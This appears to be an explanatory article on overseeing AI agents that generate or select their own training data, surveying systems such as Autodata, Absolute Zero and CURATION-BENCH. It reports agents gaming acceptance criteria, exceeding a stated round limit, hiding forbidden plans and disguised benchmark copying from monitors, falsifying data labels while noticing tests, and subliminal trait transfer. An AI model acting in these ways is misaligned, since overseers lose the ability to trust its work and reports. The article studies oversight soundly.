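# Governing AI agents that decide for themselves what data to generate

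## What does it mean for an AI agent to set its own data-generation objectives?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor and acting on the results. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text. The word "agent" has no settled definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, quote OpenAI, which defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic, whose definition depends on whether the model directs its own process and tool use. Completing a task independently is different from deciding how to do it, and the distinction matters a good deal when the task is generating data.

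Models learn patterns from examples called training data. Developers hold back other examples as test data, to measure how a model performs on material it was not trained on. An example used to be a sentence or a labelled picture, but for agents it is more often a whole task. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *AutoDataBench* that such a task needs an environment in which the work can run, a verifier (a program or model that decides whether the work is correct) and a level of difficulty that suits the model being trained.

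Synthetic data is data produced by a model or a simulation rather than recorded from people or the physical world. In *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, Li, Sun and Deng (2026) point out that the word describes how the data came about and does not mean "fake". They use the term broadly, counting model-written solutions as synthetic even if people wrote the questions and a program removed the solutions that failed a check. Developers use synthetic data partly because good human-written text may be running short, and partly because training for long, multi-step work requires feedback that ordinary text does not contain.

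A data-generating agent creates, collects or selects data for training, testing or research. Its data-generation objective is what the data should achieve, such as improving a model at a specific kind of task. An agent that "sets its own objectives" may do anything from choosing the topic of the next exercise to rewriting the definition of a good exercise.

### Six decisions and who makes them

Luo and colleagues describe how a data team works today. The team runs a model on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), reads the transcripts, writes new tasks that target the model's failures, and checks each task before delivering it. The team agrees on the standard for acceptance before writing anything.

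A company that wants its model to handle invoices better has made the first of six decisions, the purpose. The second is which weakness or subject to target. For example, transcripts might show that the model trusts the newer of two conflicting documents without checking whether one replaces the other, a habit much like one that Luo and colleagues describe. The third is which sources to use, such as invented invoices, public records and perhaps customers' files. The fourth is the acceptance criterion, the test that an item or dataset must pass before anyone uses it. In AutoDataBench, part of the criterion is that the target model, the one the data should improve, solves a new task at least once and at most four times in six attempts. This excludes tasks the model always solves, which teach it nothing, and tasks it never solves, which don't show what to fix. The fifth decision is the volume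 and budget, and the sixth is when to stop.

People have long divided these decisions unevenly. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), a field study of image-labeling companies, describes a team in Sofia marking damage on photographs of cars for a Spanish client. The client supplied the photographs, the list of car parts, the software and a PDF of step-by-step instructions. The man who briefed the annotators and reviewed their work every day did not know what the client wanted the images for, and the company's founder had only a vague idea that they were for an insurance app. Better-known projects have divided the decisions in a similar way. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the researchers hired about 40 contractors and wrote detailed instructions for them. The researchers also decided that the contractors should put helpfulness first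 when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

The human labour of writing training examples began to disappear with *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022). The researchers wrote 175 tasks by hand. A program then repeatedly drew eight instructions from the pool, six human-written and two machine-written, showed them to the language model GPT-3 and prompted it to write more. The model also wrote the inputs and answers. Fixed rules removed new instructions worded too much like existing ones and those that mentioned pictures or graphs, which a text model could not process. This produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples, and training GPT-3 on them raised its score on a benchmark of unfamiliar tasks by 33 percentage points. GPT-3 supplied the topics, but the researchers had already chosen the prompts, the filters and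 the mix of examples.

AI agents differ in how much of the data-generation objective they set. The agent in AutoDataBench reads the target model's failures and works out what to write, but Luo and colleagues deliberately do not require it to "decide what makes a task good". Other systems let models make part of that decision. *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) lets a model that proposes new verifiers add up to two criteria of its own to each. In *Autodata*, Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) used fixed numerical thresholds for computer-science questions but let a judge model decide case by case for legal ones.

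| Decision | Human annotation | A fixed prompt run many times | An agent with a fixed criterion | An agent that also revises the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Client | Researchers | Developers | Developers, in broad terms |
| Weakness or subject | Client | Researchers set the range; the model fills in topics | Agent, from the target model's failures | Agent |
| Sources | Client | Researchers | Agent, within developers' limits | Agent, within developers' limits |
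| Acceptance criterion | Client writes it; annotators and reviewers apply it | Researchers, as filter rules | Developers, before the run | Agent, often from a human starting point |
| Volume and budget | Client and annotation company | Researchers | Developers set a ceiling | Developers set a ceiling; agent decides how much to use |
| When to stop | Client | Researchers | Agent, when enough items pass or the budget runs out | Agent, by a standard it may have changed |

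The table shows typical arrangements, and real projects mix its columns. The first row shows people keeping the purpose in all four cases, but this somewhat overstates their control, because a purpose such as "better at legal reasoning" rules out almost nothing. The acceptance criterion determines which items reach the model, so an agent that is allowed to revise it sets much of the objective in practice, even if a person wrote the stated purpose.

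Revising criteria is a normal part of judging data, so people need not fix every criterion in advance and forbid changes. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners grade language model outputs and found that they kept refining their standards as they went, sometimes going back to change earlier grades. The researchers call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helps them work out what those criteria are. An agent that sets its own objectives may revise the criteria itself, possibly without anyone else learning of it.

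### Automation, autonomy and the absence of oversight

*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey of robots that create their own training experience, ranks methods by how much of the objective a human still has to provide. According to the survey, each step along the ranking removes another human check. That is probably true of systems as people build them, but it is not logically necessary. Automation, autonomy and the absence of oversight tend to occur together, but each can occur without the others. A process is automated when no person does the work, autonomous when no person makes the decision, and without oversight when no person could notice a problem and intervene.

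The annotation in Sofia and Self-Instruct both involved little autonomy, although they required very different amounts of human labour. The annotators in Sofia decided almost nothing, even though they did everything by hand, whereas Self-Instruct automated nearly all of the work and researchers made the decisions that shaped the dataset.

Autonomy also varies within a single project. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define it as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They treat it as a choice separate from capability, so a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. Their scale has five levels of increasing autonomy, in which the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The scale rates how an agent works with its user overall, so a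 program that performs routine calculations unwatched in the background ranks high even though it makes no significant decisions. For data work, it is more informative to assess the agent's autonomy in each of the six decisions separately. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, apply this kind of reasoning to a car that needs its driver's confirmation to change lanes but chooses its own route.

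Baum and Laux also offer a test of whether a person still makes a decision. A person is a "gate" if nothing happens without their contribution, and a "switch" if they can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. Suppose the invoice agent proposes to relax its acceptance criterion. If the change waits for an engineer's approval, the engineer is a gate and the decision remains human. If the change takes effect unless the engineer objects within a day, the engineer is a switch and the agent has made the decision autonomously. The engineer still provides oversight, but only with the time and knowledge to object. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn of an illusion of control when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

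Li and colleagues report training a judge model to infer unstated standards from a conversation and decide whether responses met them, then retraining it over several rounds on its own earlier verdicts. Although the responses stayed the same, the judge accepted fewer of them each round and ended up rejecting nearly all of them. Its individual criticisms still looked plausible, so a person reading one round's critiques would have had little reason to worry. For this reason, someone outside the loop needs a fixed point of comparison. Li and colleagues give no figures, and the example comes from work in progress, so it cannot show how common such drift is.

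### Before, during and after the work

Oversight is people's ability to understand, direct, stop and correct the work while it can still be changed. Gaube and colleagues add that it must be deliberate, meaning that an organisation must assign someone to monitor the system and intervene when judgment, established criteria or the law requires it.

Before a run, people can state its purpose, rule out some sources and list the events that must stop the agent. During the run, they can read samples and stop it themselves. Afterwards, they can review the logs, discard items and change the instructions for the next run. Baum and Laux call these modes of oversight anticipatory, synchronous and asynchronous. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) similarly distinguishes involvement at the design stage, at run time and in hindsight, when people inspect failures.

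*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) starts from the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of supervising automated machinery as planning the task, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. Monitoring is the hardest of these to keep up, since attention fades and oddities become familiar. It also works against the reason for using an agent, because a person who approves every step might as well do the task themselves. The paper concludes that effective supervision of agents shifts toward planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards, with conditions set in advance for when a human must step in.

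Training data has an advantage over e-mails sent by an agent because it has no effect until a model trains on it, while an e-mail takes effect when it is sent. Baum and Laux class a delayed review as synchronous if it happens before the output takes effect. By that reasoning, a review between generation and training can still prevent harm, even if the agent finished its work a week earlier. This advantage disappears in systems that generate data and train on it in one continuous loop.

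### Oversight, accountability and audit

The company with the invoice tasks shows how oversight, audit and accountability differ. Halfway through a run, its agent drops the rule that every task must come with a checked answer. An engineer exercises oversight by spotting the change in the log and halting the run. Some months later, an outside examiner conducts an audit by comparing the records of the company's runs with its written data policy, and reports that the rule lapsed on two other occasions. The company's head of data is then held accountable, having to explain to the board how an agent could drop the rule at all, and may lose their job over it.

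Accountability is the duty of a named person or organisation to explain what was done and bear the consequences. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) analyses it as a relation to a forum, meaning whoever has standing to ask for information, discuss it and impose a sanction. Kun's model is the Magna Carta of 1215, which let the English barons elect twenty-five barons to hold the king to his promises. Any four of the twenty-five could bring him a complaint, backed by military force if he gave no redress. On this view, an explanation is not accountability if no consequence can follow from it. It is disputed whether anyone can be accountable in this way when an agent made the choices, and *The Synthetic Mirror* (Momha, 2025) describes an accountability deficit.

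An audit is a narrower check, made against stated criteria by someone who did not do the work. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) distinguish two activities that an audit may include. Verification determines whether a claim is true, for instance that every invoice task had a checked answer. Evaluation measures or characterises something, such as the share of those answers that are wrong. They want outsiders to do both, because a company under pressure to release a model has reasons to narrow an internal review or hurry its approval. An audit can inform oversight and accountability, but the auditor does not run the project or answer for it.

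### Why scale matters

An agent produces data from a recipe, the set of prompts, sources, filters and settings it uses, so a change to the recipe affects every item that follows. By comparison, an annotator who misreads the instructions spoils only the pictures they label, and a reviewer may catch the mistake. In a hypothetical case, a single edit that loosens a criterion enough to admit one faulty item in twenty would put a million faulty items into a dataset of twenty million.

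Self-Instruct produced 82,439 worked examples, a modest number but still too many for its researchers to read. One researcher checked 200, about one in every 400. The instruction described a valid task in 92 per cent of these, but the answer was acceptable in only 58 per cent, and 54 per cent of the examples were sound in every respect. If the sample was typical, some 38,000 examples in the full dataset contained a fault. Wang and colleagues thought that many of the flawed examples were still partly right and useful, and the gain from training on the data partly supports this. Because a dataset can evidently be useful despite many errors, it is harder to notice when a change in the generation method introduces worse ones.

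Other developers can also reuse the data an agent generates and the method used to generate it. Wang and colleagues released their dataset, and *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) reports that the developers of a model called Alpaca soon applied the Self-Instruct method with a different OpenAI model in place of GPT-3. Correcting an agent or switching it off does not change the data it has already generated, other teams' copies of that data, or the models already trained on it.

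## How do agents decide what data to make, and what do people still decide?

Data and recipes outlast the run that produced them, so it matters who made each choice behind them. Meta's Autodata system is a good example because Kulikov and colleagues published the instructions they gave to its parts.

### A question writer, two solvers and a judge

In Autodata, one language model, the main agent, directs four others. A question writer drafts a question, a weak solver and a strong solver attempt it, and a judge marks their answers. The finished data will train the weak solver. In the computer-science experiment, the weak solver was Qwen3.5-4B, which has about four billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). The strong solver was a model from the same family about a hundred times larger. Kimi-K2.6, a model from another company, acted as main agent, question writer and judge.

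Each run starts from one academic paper. The question writer reads it and produces a short context, a question, a reference answer and a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for marking answers. A quality check then rejects questions whose context gives away the answer, questions that test recall instead of reasoning, and rubrics with too few criteria. If a question passes this check, the weak solver answers it three times and the judge marks each answer against the rubric. To save computing, the strong solver gets its three attempts only if the weak solver scores low enough. When a question fails, the main agent shows the question writer all the rejected questions, grouped by the reason for rejection, and asks for an entirely new one from a different angle. The loop ends when a question passes or the agent runs out of steps.

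A question passes if the strong solver averages at least 0.65 out of 1, the weak solver averages below 0.5, and the two averages are at least 0.2 apart. A question with averages of 0.66 and 0.48 would meet the first two limits but not the third, so the agent would have to try again.

Kulikov and colleagues set these thresholds because ordinary prompting had produced questions that were too easy. On questions written in a single pass, the weak solver averaged 0.677 and the strong solver 0.696, so the strong solver had almost no advantage despite being a hundred times larger. With the thresholds in place, the agent worked through more than 10,000 papers to produce 2,800 accepted questions, each of which took 6.59 rounds on average. In 80 per cent of the failed rounds that the researchers analysed, the question was too easy for the weak solver. The first draft usually asked for a high-level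 summary of the paper, and later drafts moved towards particular algorithm steps or numerical claims. A final quality check removed more than half of the accepted questions for faults such as malformed rubrics, leaving 1,300, or roughly one for every eight papers.

The researchers used these questions for reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well. On new questions from the same agent, the small model's score rose from 0.366 to 0.632, compared with 0.500 after training on the same number of single-pass questions. Training on the agent's questions also led to a higher score on a test of single-pass questions, 0.774 compared with 0.727. However, Kimi-K2.6 wrote the questions, marked the answers during training and marked the final tests, so the small model may partly have learned to give answers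 that Kimi-K2.6 scores highly.

The paper also gives two versions of the thresholds. Under the main agent's instructions in the appendix, a question can pass with a weak average of up to 65 per cent and a strong average of 60 per cent, which is considerably looser than the standard in the main text. Readers would need the records of the run to know which standard the 1,300 questions met.

### A judge with no fixed threshold

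In legal reasoning, Kulikov and colleagues had the opposite problem. Single-pass questions based on court opinions and other legal documents were too hard for the weak solver, which averaged 0.159 while the strong solver averaged 0.717. Most of these questions would have passed the computer-science thresholds, but they made poor training data. The model being trained learns from differences in score between several attempts at the same question, so it learns nothing from a question on which every attempt scores zero.

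The researchers therefore let a judge model decide which questions were good enough. The judge receives the rubric and the scores from five attempts by the weak solver and three by the strong solver, and assesses whether the question suits the training method. It then accepts the question or sends it back with advice, such as making the question require applying a ruling step by step instead of recalling it. The agent obtained 2,800 accepted questions from 7,800 documents, after an average of 4.98 rounds. The weak solver's average score rose to 0.283, and the gap between the solvers narrowed from 55.8 points to 41.5, whereas in computer science the loop had widened it.

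The judge rated 52 per cent of the agent's questions as highly suitable for training, compared with 4.8 per cent of the single-pass questions. This is weak evidence of quality, since the same judge had decided which questions to accept. The training results are more persuasive because they come from an outside benchmark, PRBench-Legal, marked by a different model, GPT-5. The small model's score rose from 0.280 to 0.377 after training on single-pass questions and to 0.441 after training on the agent's questions, above the 0.404 that the strong solver scored without this training.

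People still constrained the judge with fixed rules, which sent back any question that was longer than 1,000 characters or contained phrases typical of case summaries and exam papers, even if the judge had approved it. The researchers also told the question writer which benchmark the data should resemble. The main agent's instructions set a "hard cap" of 15 rounds of improvement, but the longest run took 19. Either the limit changed between runs or the agent did not keep to it. An agent may not follow a limit that is stated only in its prompt.

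### The loop that rewrites the agent

Autodata also has an outer loop that improves the agent by rewriting its instructions. The loop keeps a collection of agent versions. In each iteration, it picks one, favouring those with high scores, and runs it on a batch of papers. A model reads the transcripts and diagnoses why questions failed, and a coding agent edits the instructions accordingly. The loop then runs the old and new versions on papers held back for testing, and adds the new version to the collection only if it scores higher.

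The score is the share of questions that separate the two solvers, judged by thresholds close to the looser ones in the appendix. It rose from 62.1 to 79.6 per cent over 233 iterations, 126 of which produced an accepted change. In an April 2026 blog post, Kulikov and colleagues had reported a rise from 12.8 to 42.4 per cent over the same number of iterations. In the later paper, each session could run for up to six hours, which may explain some of the difference.

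The outer loop kept the numerical thresholds but changed what the scores measured. The original instructions required every rubric to include three to five criteria that deducted marks for specific errors in reasoning. The outer loop removed all of these because they lowered the strong solver's scores without helping to separate it from the weak solver. Under the new rubrics, an answer can contain a serious error and lose no marks for it. Such rubrics may well be good at separating the two solvers, but a developer might not want to train a model on them. The loop could not take that into account because it optimised only for the share of questions that passed. Kulikov and colleagues also caught agents gaming the criterion by telling the weak solver to be weak. They think that removing people from the process completely is unlikely to be desirable.

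### One model that sets and solves its own tasks

Autodata relies on documents that people chose, but *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses no documents. A single model invents programming tasks, attempts them, and learns from how well it did at both. Each task involves a program, an input and the resulting output, and the model has to work out one of these from the others. Python runs each proposed program to supply the correct answer. A program counts as valid only if it runs without errors, avoids a list of risky software packages and gives the same output twice.

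The model earns a reward for proposing a task, which depends on how often it then manages to solve it. If *s* is the share of its attempts that succeed, the reward is:

$$
r_{\text{propose}} =
\begin{cases}
0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\
1 - s & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

Suppose the model attempts each task eight times. A task it solves once scores 1 − 1/8 = 0.875, one it solves four times scores 0.5, and one it solves seven times scores 0.125. Tasks it always or never solves score 0. The formula therefore gives the highest scores to the hardest tasks that the model can still occasionally solve.

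This method raised a seven-billion-parameter coding model's average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. That was 1.8 points above the best comparable model, which had trained on tasks people collected. Zhao and colleagues' term "zero data" refers only to the last stage of training, since the model had already learned from a great deal of human text and code.

The researchers also switched off parts of the system to see what each contributed. Training the model to propose better tasks raised the score by only 1.4 points, while using only one of the three task types the researchers had designed lowered it by 3.5 points. In this test, at least, the human choice of task types mattered more than the model's learned skill at proposing tasks.

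Absolute Zero trains on its own tasks in a continuous loop, with no pause for review. In a version built on a Llama model, the researchers found a passage of reasoning about outsmarting "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They concluded that the approach "still necessitates oversight".

### How close self-made tasks come to human-made ones

Python can check a program's output, but many useful tasks, such as settling a group's shared expenses across several apps, have no ready-made check. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by making the proposer complete its own task first. The proposer explores a simulated environment, states a task, completes it and saves the environment's final state. A solver succeeds if it later reaches a matching state. The proposer can also save intermediate states, which let a solver earn partial credit for an unfinished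 task.

The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lists matching task difficulty to a learner's ability as one of three main ways in which training environments develop. Researchers still have to decide what counts as a good match. If *p* is the share of attempts that succeed, Explorer-Zero's reward for difficulty is 1 − |2*p* − 1|, which is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. A task solved in four of eight attempts earns the maximum of 1, while a task solved in one of eight earns 0.25. Absolute Zero gives the latter task 0.875, so the two formulas would steer the same model towards quite different data.

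Liu and colleagues tested the method in a simulated household (ALFWorld), a simulated science laboratory (ScienceWorld) and a set of simulated apps (AppWorld). They used a model with four billion parameters in the first two. The AppWorld results below are for a model with 30 billion parameters. The figures are percentages of tasks completed.

| Environment | Before training | Self-made tasks | Human-made tasks | Self-made, then human-made |
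|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 17.14 | 85.07 | 95.71 | 98.57 |
| ScienceWorld | 7.03 | 42.92 | 49.63 | 63.26 |
| AppWorld | 25.15 | 59.67 | 62.65 | 69.20 |

Self-made tasks produced about 92 per cent of the improvement that human-made tasks did on AppWorld, 86 per cent on ALFWorld and 84 per cent on ScienceWorld. The AppWorld result is striking because its creators reported that generating its data took five months of human effort. Training on both kinds of task worked best, but those models also trained for an extra 200 steps, which may account for some of the gain.

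People built all three environments and the tests that produced these scores. Liu and colleagues point out that their checks measure whether a solver completed a task, not whether the task was safe or appropriate. A self-made task to delete all of someone's messages could pass as easily as one to sort them.

### Agents that choose data instead of writing it

An agent can also shape a model by selecting from existing data. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this with CURATION-BENCH, a benchmark that fixes the model, the training method, the tests and the amount of data, so that only the choice of data can affect the result. In the main experiment, agents chose 10,000 examples from a pool of 665,000 to train a model that answers questions about images. In each of ten iterations per session, the agent wrote a script to select the data and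 submitted its selection, which was automatically checked for overlap with the test questions. The benchmark then trained the model and returned its scores on eight tests, which the agent could use to revise its script.

Before this training the model averaged 28.8, and training on the full pool raised it to 37.1. The best of ten random selections scored 32.5. Two published selection methods scored 33.3 and 33.2, and a third, LESS, scored 33.6. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, averaged 33.7 over three sessions, achieving 59 per cent of the gain from the full pool with 1.5 per cent of the data. Its lead over the human-designed methods was small, and some of it may come from fitting the data to the eight tests, because the agent saw its scores on them after every iteration and the researchers counted only its best attempt in each session.

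Once the agents had found an approach that worked, they mostly adjusted details such as the proportions of different sources or the limits on length. Claude Code tried a new kind of strategy in only 27 per cent of its iterations, and giving it a list of strategies or a set of research papers did not raise its best score. When Kang and colleagues required it to adapt a published method in every iteration, that share rose to 67 per cent. Its best score was then 34.9, higher than two published methods achieved with ten times as much data, but its average rose only to 34.0. Requiring the agent to cite evidence for every change made its choices better grounded but lowered the average to 32.9. People can therefore influence an agent's choice of data by prescribing how it searches, but they cannot easily predict the effect. Kang and colleagues recommend treating the resulting datasets as candidates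 for review, partly because an agent might remove under-represented examples.

*AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), which has almost the same name as Meta's system but comes from a different team, selects data for pre-training, the first and largest stage of a language model's training. An agent wrote programs that selected about 14.4 million documents from a collection of 553 million. The programs could use features such as a document's length, topic, variety of wording and predictability. Testing every program on a large model would have taken too much computation, so the researchers trained a small model on a sample of each selection, which took about ten minutes. Each search lasted 200 steps.

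For models of up to 897 million parameters, the best programs led to significantly better predictions of unseen text than random selection or three human-designed methods. But the improvement over random selection was tiny. At the smallest model size, prediction error fell from 0.9484 to 0.9475 bits per byte of text. At 1.3 billion parameters the advantage disappeared, and improvements on 22 other tasks were not statistically significant. One reason may be that other researchers had already filtered the collection carefully, which left little to gain.

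The programs also depended heavily on which language model ran the agent. Of the 200 programs that GPT-5.5 wrote in one search, 178 used the documents' topics, compared with two of the 200 that Gemini 3 Pro wrote. A developer who chooses the agent's model therefore also influences which documents end up in the training data, probably without realising it.

### Why the same kind of agent scores so badly on AutoDataBench

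These results seem hard to square with AutoDataBench, on which no agent scored above 0.20 out of 1 when it had 45 minutes per task. Luo and colleagues gave five agents 24 existing tasks, along with records of a target model's six attempts at each. For every task, an agent had to write a new one that would bring out the same behaviours in the target model. The score for each new task is:

$$
\text{score} = \text{gate} \times \text{difficulty} \times \text{quality}
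$$

The gate is 0 if the task has any of eight serious defects, such as a verifier that never checks the answer or a plot that only changes the names in the original task. Otherwise it is 1. Difficulty is 1 if the target model solves the task in one to four of six attempts, as the acceptance criterion requires, and 0 otherwise. Quality depends on how many behaviours the task brings out from a list the agent never sees, and 60 per cent of them earns full marks. If the list has five behaviours, full marks require three, so a sound task of suitable difficulty that brings out two scores 1 × 1 × 2/3, or about 0.67. If the target model solves that task five times out of six, the score drops to 0.

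The best agent, Kimi K3, scored 0.184. Difficulty was the main obstacle, as only 14.6 to 25 per cent of each agent's tasks fell within the required difficulty range. Tasks that passed both the gate and the difficulty test scored well on quality, averaging 0.70 to 0.97.

An agent can work out from the records what kind of mistake to provoke, but it has to run the target model on a draft to find out how often the draft defeats it. The agents could run these tests but did so badly. Luo and colleagues found that all five tended to spend most of the session reading the records and leave testing until the last few minutes. They also made large changes after a test and delivered the new version without testing it again. Sometimes they built a trap into a task and then, to be fair, explained it in the instructions, which made the task easy.

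Staying close to the original task helped with difficulty but increased the risk of copying it. DeepSeek V4 Pro was both an author and the target model, roughly like a model writing data for its own successor. It had the most tasks in the right range, 12 out of 48, but only five passed the gate, and its overall score was the lowest.

Kimi K3's score rose from 0.184 to 0.541 when it was given more time, 180 minutes per task. It produced more usable tasks, but the cost of each hardly changed, going from $11.88 to $12.62. The longer sessions also used the model's highest reasoning setting, so Luo and colleagues cannot separate the effect of that setting from that of the extra time.

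The low scores do not contradict Autodata's gains, because AutoDataBench counts every task that an agent delivers, whereas Autodata discards failures. Autodata's agent did not succeed much more often. It never produced an accepted question for most papers, and even for the papers where it did, fewer than one round in six succeeded. A high failure rate means more work for each accepted example, but it does not make the accepted examples worse. AutoDataBench tasks also require more than Autodata's, since each needs its own environment and verifier, while Autodata's agent writes only a question and a rubric. AutoDataBench does not include training, so it does not test whether tasks that expose a weakness also help to correct it.

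### Which decisions people kept

In all these systems, people chose the purpose of the data and set the limits on volume and budget. The systems differed in how they divided the other four decisions between people and agents.

| System | Weakness or subject | Sources | Acceptance criterion | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autodata, computer science | People chose the field; the agent chose each question | People | People set the thresholds; a model wrote the rubrics | People, by a fixed rule |
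| Autodata, legal reasoning | People chose the field; the agent chose each question | People, though the agent could skip documents | A judge model, subject to people's overriding rules | The judge model, with a limit set by people |
| Absolute Zero | People chose three types of task; the model chose each task | The model | People, through program checks and a reward formula | People |
| Explorer-Zero | The model, within environments that people built | People | People wrote the filters and rewards; the model's own result defined success | People |
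| CURATION-BENCH | Agent | People | The agent chose the examples; people chose the tests and the overlap check | People |
| AutoData for pre-training | Agent | People | The agent wrote the selection rule; people chose the measure of success | People |
| AutoDataBench | People chose the original task; the agent chose which behaviours to target | Agent | People set the scoring rules; another model listed the behaviours | Agent, within a time limit |

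Autodata's outer loop would change the table's first row, because it also lets an agent rewrite the rules for the rubrics. The table may make human control look more secure than it is in commercial work. Researchers have reason to fix the sources, the budget and the stopping point because they want to measure the effect of one thing at a time. A company that just wants a better model has less reason to fix them.

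## What can go wrong in training data that no person has read?

A company that lets an agent make most of the decisions about what data to generate tends to check only whether the data meets the acceptance criterion and whether the trained model does well on tests. Harmful data can pass both checks. The agent may meet the criterion in a way its developers never intended, or the model may learn something nobody wanted from the dataset as a whole, even though each item is sound.

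### Meeting the criterion but missing the purpose

Autodata's agents sometimes gamed their criterion, and an experiment at Anthropic gives an idea of how often agents cheat when developers have taken precautions. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that look for ways to train bad behaviour out of other models. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten alignment failures, or ways a model departs from what its developers intend. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). For each failure, the researchers chose a small open model with plenty of room to improve.

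Four agents first survey the literature on the failure. Five more then work in parallel for up to 48 hours, each proposing a training method and the data for it and describing both in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitoring model reads the code and rejects methods that use benchmark questions, copy answers from a stronger model or differ from their written description. Each agent then trains the target model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scores it on three to five benchmarks. The agents have the names of the benchmarks but never see the questions.

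The score on each benchmark is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training closes:

$$
\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}
$$

A model whose score rises from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half of its gap to 1.0. The agents try to raise the geometric mean of these shares across benchmarks, which penalizes uneven progress. For example, closing 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks gives a geometric mean of 0.4, while the ordinary average is 0.57.

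Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. On deception they averaged 85 per cent over several runs, while methods from six experienced safety researchers averaged 20 per cent. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, for all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents did not know about, and the methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

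After each run, another monitor searched the transcripts for cheating. It found 39 cases among 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 cases, the agent re-ran the same model hoping to get a higher score by chance, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, it wrote training data that copied a benchmark's format while trying to hide the resemblance, and in eight it tried to hide a forbidden plan from the reviewer. A few cases involved more than one of these. Only one case, a lucky re-run, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a method that the researchers reported.

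The true number may be higher, because Claude Opus 4.8 was both the model being checked for cheating and the model doing the checking, and the monitor depended partly on agents writing down what they were doing. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, but warns that the same approach might not work on future models.

A less conspicuous problem involved no cheating. Anthropic wrote that the agents improved the models "without degrading capabilities", and the experiment had a rule meant to ensure this. A method failed if the trained model scored lower than before on a test of knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following and the two 95 per cent confidence intervals did not overlap. But each test had only 200 or 300 questions, so a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count. Instruction-following got worse for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in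 five of them, and every one of these methods passed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the rule excludes a collapse in capability but cannot show that capability is unchanged. Agents also gained nothing by reducing a loss that was already too small for the rule to detect.

In a further experiment, the training method was fixed and the agent could only create data. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Improvement was measured with Petri, an automated audit in which one model invents scenarios to provoke another into misbehaving. After more than 50 attempts, the best dataset had about 2,400 examples and closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. This is impressive for so little data, but the agent had been optimising for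 the same audit used to score it. The researchers also did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

Using several benchmarks and keeping one hidden seems to help. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the results did not generalise. But this only works for harms that someone has already learned to measure, and only if the agent does not tamper with the measurements. In one set of tests summarised in Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 per cent of runs and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in 0.17 per cent. Apollo, which tests models for deception, was not reassured by the lower figure, because Astra had remarked on being tested in 41 to 51 per cent of samples and Apollo had only three days to examine it.

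### Traits that no single item shows

An honest agent with a good criterion can still produce data that changes a model in unwanted ways. One strange example is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. In one experiment, they told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and asked it to continue sequences of random numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A program removed every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, so the data had no words in it. The researchers then trained a "student" model on the remaining answers. When asked to name its favourite animal, the student chose cats more often than it had before the training.

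Cloud and colleagues found that the effect depended on the teacher and the student starting from the same underlying model or closely matched ones, as is common when a company uses a model to write data for its next version. The same parameters affect many of a model's outputs, so the instruction to love cats also slightly alters which digits the teacher produces. A student that learns to produce the same digits can acquire some of the teacher's liking for cats. Schrodi and colleagues later found that the signal lay in the digits on which the two models would have differed, and that the effect vanished when those digits were left out of the training.

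In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that all this depends on a particular shortcut in training. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original parameters alone and learns a small correction to them. For a grid of parameters W₀, the new grid is

$$
W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA
$$

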